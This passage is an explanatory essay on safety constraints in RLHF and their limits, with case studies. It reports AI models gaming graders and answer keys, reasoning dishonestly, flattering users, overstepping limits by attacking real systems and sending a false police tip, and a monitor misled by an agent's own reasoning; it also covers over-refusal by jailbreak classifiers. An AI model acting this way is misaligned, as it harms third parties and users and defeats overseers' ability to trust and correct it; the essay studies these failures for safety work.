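minus the usual KL penalty. In the table above, the average penalty before multiplying by λ is 1.5 in every row, because only the ten harmful answers count. Once an answer is safe, training improves only its helpfulness. The weight λ rises as long as any answer in the batch is unsafe, up to a maximum, and never falls.

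| Model and training method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better on every measure, but GPT-4's results were much less favourable than the cost model's. Part of the difference must come from the prompts, since GPT-4 graded answers to a mostly different set. But the cost model had also supplied the training signal, so some of the answers it graded may have exploited its mistakes. GPT-4's figures are the better evidence for RePO, and they still favour it by more than 20 percentage points.

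In theory, the method enforces a limit on every answer if λ can grow without bound. An ordinary language model can't strictly meet such a limit, because it gives every possible text some probability, however small. If λ has a maximum, a harmful answer can also outscore a harmless one. For example, if λ stops at 2, an answer with a harm score of 0.5 loses only 1 point, so an extra 1.5 points of helpfulness would more than make up for it.

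### Testing the limit on separate prompts

The average cost in training is also only an estimate. A model may appear to meet the limit because the sample of prompts was lucky, or because training has fitted those prompts too closely. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. During training, their method adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to the average, so the policy has to stay within the limit with room to spare. The finished model then answers the reserved prompts, and the method computes an upper bound on its true average cost:

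$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here *C̄* is the average cost in the test, *s* is the standard deviation of the costs, *m* is the number of answers, and *t* comes from Student's *t*-distribution and depends on how confident the developer wants to be. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

In the earlier example, the 90 answers at −2 and 10 at 15 have a standard deviation of about 5.1. With those 100 answers and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average is about 0.36, so the model fails. With 4,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound is about −0.2, and the model passes. The larger sample gives stronger evidence that the average is below zero, but a tenth of the answers are still harmful.

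In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, none of the models that passed had a true average cost above the limit. The method was supposed to fail at most 10% of the time, and a method that failed exactly that often would have had about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. Chittepu and colleagues also trained a Llama model once under each of five limits. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated the new method's more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

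The guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common or be worded differently. A less obvious problem is that they trained the cost model on the harmlessness rankings without the safe-or-unsafe labels. The statistics are sound, but they concern the average of the cost model's scores, and this training doesn't fix the zero point of those scores, which may be arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score could make a model that passes the test fail.

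### Did the cost model react to keywords?

A constraint also depends on the cost model scoring answers correctly. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model scores answers more by alarming words than by meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The reply is that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless and rather unhelpful answer at 0.80, on the unsafe side of its boundary.

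The pattern also appeared in larger tests. Pandit and colleagues collected Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts, judged them with the older cost model and a new one, and had human experts review the answers that either model marked as safe. The older model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The new model marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The older model had therefore flagged at least 628 safe answers as unsafe. On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless requests with alarming words, the older model's verdicts on Safe RLHF's answers scored 0.07, compared with 0.91 for the new model's.

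These results show that the older cost model flagged far too much on these prompts, but they don't isolate keywords as the cause. A cost model with its zero point in the wrong place would also flag nearly everything, including polite refusals. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' test, where a published Safe RLHF cost model marked about 91% of the Alpaca-based model's answers as safe. The prompts probably account for much of the difference, since Pandit and colleagues deliberately included sensitive topics and attempts to trick the model. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in their alarming words would test the keyword explanation better.

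Pandit and colleagues also blame the way the older loss mixes rankings with labels. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. In their example, a safe answer is ranked as more harmful than another safe answer with a cost of −0.9, and its own cost ends up at about 0.1. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels with every comparison. In the example, that loss is lowest when the answer's cost is −0.45, halfway between the other answer's cost and zero, and comparisons with safe answers alone can never push it above zero. The objection holds only if each label counts once per answer instead of once per pair.

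The new cost model learned from 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. The labels mark any information that could help with wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so answers to a dual-use request would tend to be labelled unsafe even when the user was a worried tenant. Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than their own cost model did. The two results may differ because Pandit and colleagues chose their training data to include harmless answers with sensitive words.

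The second change is a fixed penalty. The policy maximises

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C,\, 0)$$

where *J<sub>C</sub>* is now the average cost minus the limit. This resembles RePO's formula, but the maximum applies to the average instead of to each answer, so safe answers can still make up for harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average. Their costs run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the line between safe and unsafe. If the limit on the average were also 0.5, half the answers could have a cost of 1 as long as the other half had a cost of 0.

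They prove that the average exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. For a largest reward of 10 and an excess of 0.1, λ would have to be 100. The proof assumes that the average reward is never negative. Without that assumption, λ would have to be twice as large. In practice they chose a moderate λ by experiment, because a value of 30 kept every answer in the safe region but made many much less helpful.

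On 120 prompts designed to trick the model, the new cost model classified 106 of the new method's answers as safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, they preferred the new method's answer for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. Because the new method changes both the cost model and the penalty, these comparisons can't show which change helped.

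### Applying the limit without retraining

A constraint can also guide a model that is already trained. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model's parameters unchanged. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the method returns the one with the highest *R* − λ*C*. A small set of sample prompts is enough to find λ, the only unknown.

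The search is simple because raising λ can never raise the average cost. Suppose a model is equally likely to write two answers to a prompt. One has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Using the formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, with a KL weight of 1, the results are:

| λ | Share of the harmful answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
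| 0 | 73% | 1.9 |
| 0.52 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | −0.8 |

If the limit is zero, the search tries values of λ in between until it settles near 0.52. A smaller λ breaks the limit, and a larger one reduces helpfulness more than necessary. The policy at the calibrated value still writes the harmful answer a quarter of the time, because the limit again applies to the average.

For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Of the methods that don't retrain the model, choosing among whole answers with this weight gave the best balance, though Safe RLHF's was better. The newer method's advantage is that changing the limit requires a new search instead of a new training run.

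The evaluation leaves it unclear what the cost scores measure. When GPT-4o-mini graded the chosen answers, its ratings hardly changed as λ went from 0 to 0.6 to 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the grader, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models they used as evaluators. GPT-4o-mini may well have merged the two qualities into one general rating. But some of the improvement in cost scores may also reflect little real reduction in harm. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

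### Why a limit is equivalent to some fixed weight

The weight that Safe RLHF adjusts during training eventually has to settle at or near some value. Could a developer who knew the final value have used it from the start?

For the earlier question about burglars and front-door locks, suppose the complete answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a cost of 2, while the safe overview has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a cost of −1. If the average cost can't exceed zero and there is no KL penalty, the best policy gives the complete answer a third of the time and the overview otherwise. Its average cost is 0 and its average helpfulness is 0.7.

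With a fixed weight of 0.1 on the cost, the complete answer scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the overview scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Every mixture of the two also scores 0.7, including the one that solves the constrained problem, so the constrained optimum maximises a fixed weighted sum.

This works in general because policies can be mixed. Each policy is a point on a graph of average helpfulness against average cost. Choosing at random between two policies can give any point on the line between them, so the upper edge of the set of possible points never curves inward. This means a straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge with every other policy on or below it. The slope of the line is the weight λ for which that point is the best available.

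Paternain and colleagues proved this property, called strong duality or a zero duality gap, for constrained reinforcement learning, where it isn't obvious because the problem isn't convex in the policy. The result requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition). For a chat model, refusing everything would normally be such a policy. The result also means that varying the limit gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the weight.

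Setting a limit is still easier for the developer. "Keep the average cost below −3" is more meaningful than "use a weight of 1.4", and nobody knows in advance which weight corresponds to which limit. The limit may also help during training, before the policy reaches its optimum. That could be why Safe RLHF beat all seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried, although an untested weight, such as 1.5, might have done better than those seven.

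But the limit adds no information about behaviour that the judges don't score. The constrained optimum maximises *R* − λ*C* for some λ, so the equal-scores argument applies to it as to any other combination rule. RePO's penalty and the standard deviation in the high-confidence method also depend only on the scores. A limit on average cost could make things slightly worse, because a flattering reply with a very low cost can offset a harmful answer elsewhere.

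### Where the equivalence can fail

The tie in the lock example causes a practical problem. At a weight of exactly 0.1, a policy that always gives burglary instructions scores as well as the right mixture, even though it breaks the limit. At any smaller weight the complete answer always scores higher, and at any larger weight the overview does. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed combination of rewards ensures that the robot learns to do this.

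Moving the weight doesn't fully solve this, because the weight can keep crossing the tie, which makes the policy switch back and forth between the two answers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the behaviour over the whole run meets the requirements and comes close to the best possible reward, but the policy at any single step may not, and a developer usually releases the model from a single step. The KL penalty helps because it makes the best policy change smoothly with λ instead of jumping from one answer to another. In the formulation that Chittepu and colleagues used in 2026, each λ has exactly one best policy, so the right fixed weight gives the constrained optimum.

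Neural networks raise a separate difficulty because the proof relies on mixing policies freely. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent the mixture at all. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. For example, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100 if the network's action probabilities can come within a total of 0.01 of any policy's in every state, rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the multiplier is 1. When they gave the agent in the bridge example a coarser representation of the grid, the gap grew, and with the coarsest one the agent couldn't learn a successful route.

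They also caution that many networks used for control aren't flexible enough, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action. That matters less for language models, which output a probability for every possible next token. The bigger uncertainty for language models is whether training finds the best policy for a given λ. The convergence proof assumes that training comes within a fixed distance of the best policy, which is hard to check for a model with billions of parameters.

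Stricter limits can break the equivalence even with a perfect network. Peng and colleagues note that a limit on every answer may violate Slater's condition, which is one reason they chose a penalty that only rises. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The example has a positive duality gap, which disappears when the uncertainty is removed. The closest parallel for a chat model would be a limit on harm over a long conversation, where the developer doesn't know how users will react to each reply.

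## Three test cases: flattery, dishonesty and reckless actions by agents

The example of the flattered business plan has so far been simplified to two judges. In OpenAI's account, the real update was more complicated, because one part of the training had discouraged flattery and several changes together outweighed it.

### How flattery got past GPT-4o's rewards

By spring 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For updates like these, it often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. During reinforcement learning, it used several reward signals to rate whether each answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

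The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among them the new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

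At least one signal pushed against flattery, then, so the reward didn't have a complete coverage gap. The trouble was how little that signal counted after the update. Suppose the original reward gives a flattering answer 0.3 points less than a frank one, and each of three changes moves the difference 0.12 points in flattery's favour. With a KL weight of 0.1, the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives:

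| Changes included | Reward for flattery minus reward for frankness | Odds of flattery, relative to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.05 times |
| Any one | −0.18 | 0.17 times |
| Any two | −0.06 | 0.55 times |
| All three | +0.06 | 1.8 times |

A developer who tries each change alone finds that training still makes flattery much rarer. Only the full combination makes it more common. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights, and memory doesn't fit the sum neatly because it changes what the model reads about a user, not how a judge scores the answer. (OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.)

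The remedy depends on whether the problem is dilution or a true gap. Reweighting the signals can't help if none of them responds to flattery. Here one did, so giving it more weight, or giving the clicks less, could have restored the balance without new labels. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter explanation, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would probably help the user with the business plan, who may be pleased at first but much less so after losing $30,000. It would help less when people never discover that they were flattered.

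### Why the launch tests passed

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update had also added to the reward. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on a test of approval, so the trial was weak evidence that the update was an improvement.

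Some expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They weren't looking for sycophancy specifically, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

A failed safety test could block a launch, but those tests mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, yet the updated model reportedly endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. This suggests that tests on a subject don't necessarily check for flattery about it. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch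 process. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured whether the model complied.

A division between helpfulness and safety probably did some damage here. Flattery counted as personality, which had a less formal review than safety did. The effect resembles a trait missing from two sets of labelling guidelines because each was written as if the other covered it. It's hard to blame a split in the training itself. OpenAI describes many signals with adjustable weights, and a joint reward model trained on the same clicks would also have learned to favor agreement.

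The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let problems with personality, reliability and deception block future launches, even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to add sycophancy tests to the launch process. In October 2025, it said it was adding emotional reliance (an unhealthy attachment to the model) to its standard safety tests.

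OpenAI also changed its rewards. According to its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, the developers scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used that score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of live use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are large improvements, but if the tests used the same kind of grader as the training, the model may have learned some of that grader's quirks as well as better behaviour.

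### Honesty without a judge of its own

There was at least a signal against flattery. Honesty was less well covered, because developers divided their data into helpfulness and harm and didn't label honesty separately. They expected the helpfulness labels to cover it, since a false answer doesn't help anyone.

That works only if annotators notice what is false. Take pairs in which one answer is true and the other is false but more pleasing. Say that annotators notice the error with probability *q* and then choose the true answer. When they don't notice, they choose the false one with probability *p*. The true answer wins with probability

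$$P(\text{true wins}) = q + (1-q)(1-p)$$

If annotators notice a fifth of the errors and otherwise pick the more pleasing answer 70% of the time, the true answer wins only 44% of comparisons. A judge that learns this exactly will score the false answer about 0.24 points higher. To make the judge merely indifferent, annotators would have to notice

$$q = \frac{p - 0.5}{p}$$

of the errors, or about 29% here. If the false answer were attractive enough to win 90% of the time when nobody noticed, they would need to catch 44%. Some fact-checking can therefore still leave a judge that prefers falsehoods.

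A harm judge corrects this only when the error is dangerous and the judge's annotators know the facts, so it might catch the advice about charcoal but not the wrong date for the Suez Canal.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that this happened in practice, though the models it examined are now several generations old. In Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons, agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with a helpful explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher almost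 half the time. Part of the 95% may therefore be due to the reward model scoring detailed answers above brief ones.

Newer reward models look better but still have this weakness. Those tested in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* favoured correcting the user on most factual prompts, but not all. Training one judge on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels doesn't reliably help either, since Tanwar and Atanasova's joint judges did about as badly on deceptively helpful answers as judges trained on helpfulness alone.

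### Falsehood and dishonesty are different targets

A model that gives the wrong date for a canal because its training data was wrong is mistaken, and a label based on the facts can correct it. A model is dishonest when its answer differs from the conclusion it reached in its reasoning. Checking the answer against the facts won't always reveal this dishonesty, because a dishonest answer can match the expected one.

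*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports examples from the training of Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 Anthropic model. Anthropic used a language model to flag training episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it, which the company calls biased reasoning. In 15.5% of the flagged episodes, Mythos 5 guessed at the answer key. In one, it worked out that the correct answer was 7, then submitted 6 because it thought the key probably had 6. In another 18.6%, it made up an excuse for giving up. In one of these, it called a task infeasible, had second thoughts, and declared it impossible anyway.

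Between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's training was flagged, depending on the stage, so guessing at the key occurred in perhaps one episode in 200 to 400. Though uncommon, this guessing exposes a limit on truthfulness labels. If the answer in the key is indeed 6, an accuracy judge rewards the answer that the model had rejected. A helpfulness judge that reads only the final answer, like DeepSeek-R1's, gets no sign that the reasoning supported 7.

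The number of judges seems to matter less here than what input they receive and what their labels measure. DeepSeek-AI had two judges and still checked for inaccurate information in the helpfulness comparisons, while a developer with one judge might not check for truth at all. The early division into helpful and harmless data did make that omission easier, because neither group of annotators was asked mainly about truth.

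### What Claude did during cybersecurity tests

An agent may take thousands of actions before it returns an answer, and its answer may reveal almost nothing about them. Anthropic's September assessment concerns four incidents of this kind. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, a standard exercise known as capture the flag. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. The incidents covered seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

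Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used access from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model decided it was working inside a replica of the entire internet, broke into an outside system, and stopped once it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

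Anthropic first described three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the incidents also reflected two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness here means a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

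Anthropic based the new view on a closer reading of the models' actions and written reasoning, on analyses of their internal activity, and on rerunning them from points in the original transcripts. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same system outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

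A separate incident suggests the configuration error may not be the full explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

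Milder cases have occurred outside these exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers models that exploited a software flaw, worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

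### A finished task and a bad action

A judge that reads only final answers could have missed all of this. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the final answer is a short string of characters. A run that stays within the exercise and a run that breaks into a stranger's database can return the same string, and the judge would then have to score them equally. The equal-scores argument therefore also applies to what happens before the answer.

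Recklessness can also gain an advantage, because it sometimes finishes tasks that caution can't. Suppose success earns 1 point, careful attempts succeed with probability *p*<sub>c</sub>, and reckless attempts succeed with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>. If a second judge catches reckless attempts with probability *d* and subtracts *k* points, caution has the higher average reward only when

$$d\,k > p_r - p_c$$

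If recklessness raises the success rate from 30% to 60% and the penalty is one point, the second judge has to catch more than 30% of reckless attempts to deter them. Without that judge, *d* is zero, and recklessness is rewarded whenever it raises the success rate.

An agent has even more incentive to break the rules when a task can't be done within them. Careful attempts then always fail and earn no reward, so even a small chance of succeeding by breaking the rules is worth more than stopping.

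Anthropic's training records contain examples of this reasoning. The largest group of flagged episodes, 42.1%, consisted of variations on "The tests won't check this". In one example, Mythos 5 recognised that closing and restarting a program would technically break its instructions, then correctly noted that the grade depended only on the final state of the files, so the judge could not detect a restart.

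Anthropic doesn't conclude that grading Claude on results taught it to be reckless. If the rewards were steadily encouraging the flagged episodes, these should have become more common as training went on. They didn't, and for Mythos 5 they became less common. The company also looked for a root cause of biased reasoning and found no definitive one.

It does suspect that reward hacking is the main reason some models cross boundaries more than others. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, none of eight Claude production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. This shows that heavy exposure to flawed rewards can lead a model to carry out such an attack, but it doesn't establish how much exposure Mythos 5 had.

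The incidents also do not show that separate judges for helpfulness and safety caused the behaviour. In its account of the training, Anthropic describes flawed tasks and a lack of practice in stopping, not a conflict between two such judges. A single joint judge that read only the final text would also have missed the agent's actions. The incidents suggest that adding a safety judge to an agent's training achieves little unless the judge also receives those actions.

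### The false police tip

Sometimes a judge needs to know where the text went. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

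A helpfulness judge could reasonably approve, because the model had invented a plausible task for the page and completed it. The text is polite and contains nothing from the usual lists of harmful content, so a safety judge that read only the text might approve too. The harm comes from sending it to real detectives about a real death. To recognise this, a judge would need to see the text and know where it was being sent and that the form was live. To recognise that the text was false, it would also need the rest of the page.

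The written rules had the same gap. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though Anthropic says this view may change. If that reading is right, a judge trained to detect an intention to deceive would also have missed the tip. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it from Anthropic more than two months later.

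### Rewarding a model for stopping

One way to handle impossible tasks is to reward the model for stopping. Anthropic builds some training tasks by adding a legitimate obstacle to an ordinary task that makes it impossible. The model gets its reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. In the terms used above, a careful run now gets a full point and a reckless one gets nothing.

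This depends on knowing which tasks are impossible. If a developer gave half a point for stopping on any task, a model with a 30% chance of honest success would score higher on average by giving up immediately. Anthropic had a similar worry when it trained Mythos 5. It had early versions of a few of these tasks, but there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

Anthropic trained two versions. One included the new tasks, and the other left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release as Mythos 5.

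This is closer to the conflict between helpfulness and safety than anything in the incidents. People could notice the gain in usability within a few hours of work, while the loss in alignment appeared as a small change in a noisy measurement. The tests also didn't include an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its limits. Weighting the alignment score or setting a limit on it would have made little difference, because the score barely reflected the loss in alignment.

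Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake, and it no longer believes the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness. In a follow-up experiment, it returned to a point midway through Mythos 5's training, when biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Further training with a wider set of alignment tasks lowered the average to about 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which had started from the same point, averaged about 4.1. The size of the effect is uncertain because the evaluation used 12 invented scenarios graded by a language model, but comparing two versions trained from the same point is much cleaner than comparing different models.

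Newer models also do better in simulations. Anthropic ran 150 trials of a capture-the-flag exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone. It also counted attempts to leave a closed test environment during ordinary programming and data tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
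|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the closed environment, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A developer who tested only for escape attempts might have thought the problem solved. In every harmful run, though, the model believed, correctly, that something in the situation was fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

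### When the judge reads the reasoning too

If judging only the final answer is too narrow, a natural remedy is to show the judge everything, including the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested this after the fact on three of the incidents. One system it tested, from its coding product Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it happens. Another, an offline monitor, reviews transcripts afterwards to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour.

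| Incident | Actions that the Claude Code check would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably because the model had described the harm |

The offline monitor failed on the most serious incident. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. Including the reasoning had made the monitor less accurate because the agent being judged had written it.

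Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. With the internal research model, the monitor probably succeeded only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it, since the actions alone gave little indication that anything had gone wrong. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm.

The Claude Code check had a different weakness. It blocked few of the internal model's actions, perhaps because the run looked unusually like a normal exercise and the check was instructed to allow normal exercise activity. That exception made sense for legitimate tests, but it also covered an attack on a real system. Stricter instructions would risk blocking more legitimate work. Anthropic leaves both this check and its cyber classifiers out of cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much of the work the evaluations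 require.

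## Classifiers that screen conversations after training

Anthropic's check on proposed actions runs after training, while people are using the model. One mistaken score among thousands has little effect in training, but a mistake during use either blocks a legitimate user or lets something harmful through. Some developers have therefore trained judges for use after training to detect very few kinds of harm.

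### From written rules to a blocked reply

The best-documented example is Anthropic's constitutional classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was built to stop people from using jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards) to get help with weapons of mass destruction.

Developers first write a constitution, a set of plain-language rules in two lists. For chemical weapons, one list covers harmful content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals, and the other covers permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications.

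Next, a language model that hasn't learned to refuse writes requests and answers for the rules in both lists. Each example comes from a known rule, so nobody has to label it by hand. The researchers remove accidental refusals and add translations and paraphrases of the remaining examples. They then use this data and a pool of ordinary harmless text to train two classifiers, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the policy's output.

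The output classifier can't wait for the end of a reply, because users see the text as the policy writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability *p* that the full reply will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the reply at the first token *t* where

$$\max(p_1, \dots, p_t) > \text{threshold}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop a reply with estimates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.20 at the third token, even though the fourth estimate is low again. In about 1.2% of simulated attacks, the system stopped the reply only after some harmful information had appeared.

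Someone still has to choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks without blocking too many harmless conversations. For longer conversations in one public collection of real chats, for example, they let the classifiers raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point.

### What the first system achieved

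Adding classifiers for chemical weapons raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 14% to over 95% on attacks that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The classifiers would affect chemists more than most users. They blocked 3.4% of real users' harmless chemistry questions, in addition to those the model itself refused. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a standard academic test and 26% of those in a much harder, expert-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the smaller ones may have been too weak at chemistry.

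These figures come from automated tests. In a separate test on an earlier prototype that covered a wider range of weapons, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. None of them got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for release. The low refusal rate and the success against human attackers therefore came from different systems. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

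### Why permitted content helps to catch attacks

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the synthetic examples of permitted content, keeping only the pool of ordinary harmless text. Putting the examples back improved robustness against attacks by over 40%.

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch harmful requests because it allows a lower threshold for blocking. Suppose a developer is willing to block 1% of harmless chemistry questions. If a classifier scores 99% of them below 0.3, the threshold can be 0.3. A classifier that hasn't learned to recognize harmless chemistry might give many of them scores up to 0.8. The threshold then has to rise to 0.8, and every harmful request that scores between 0.3 and 0.8 gets through.

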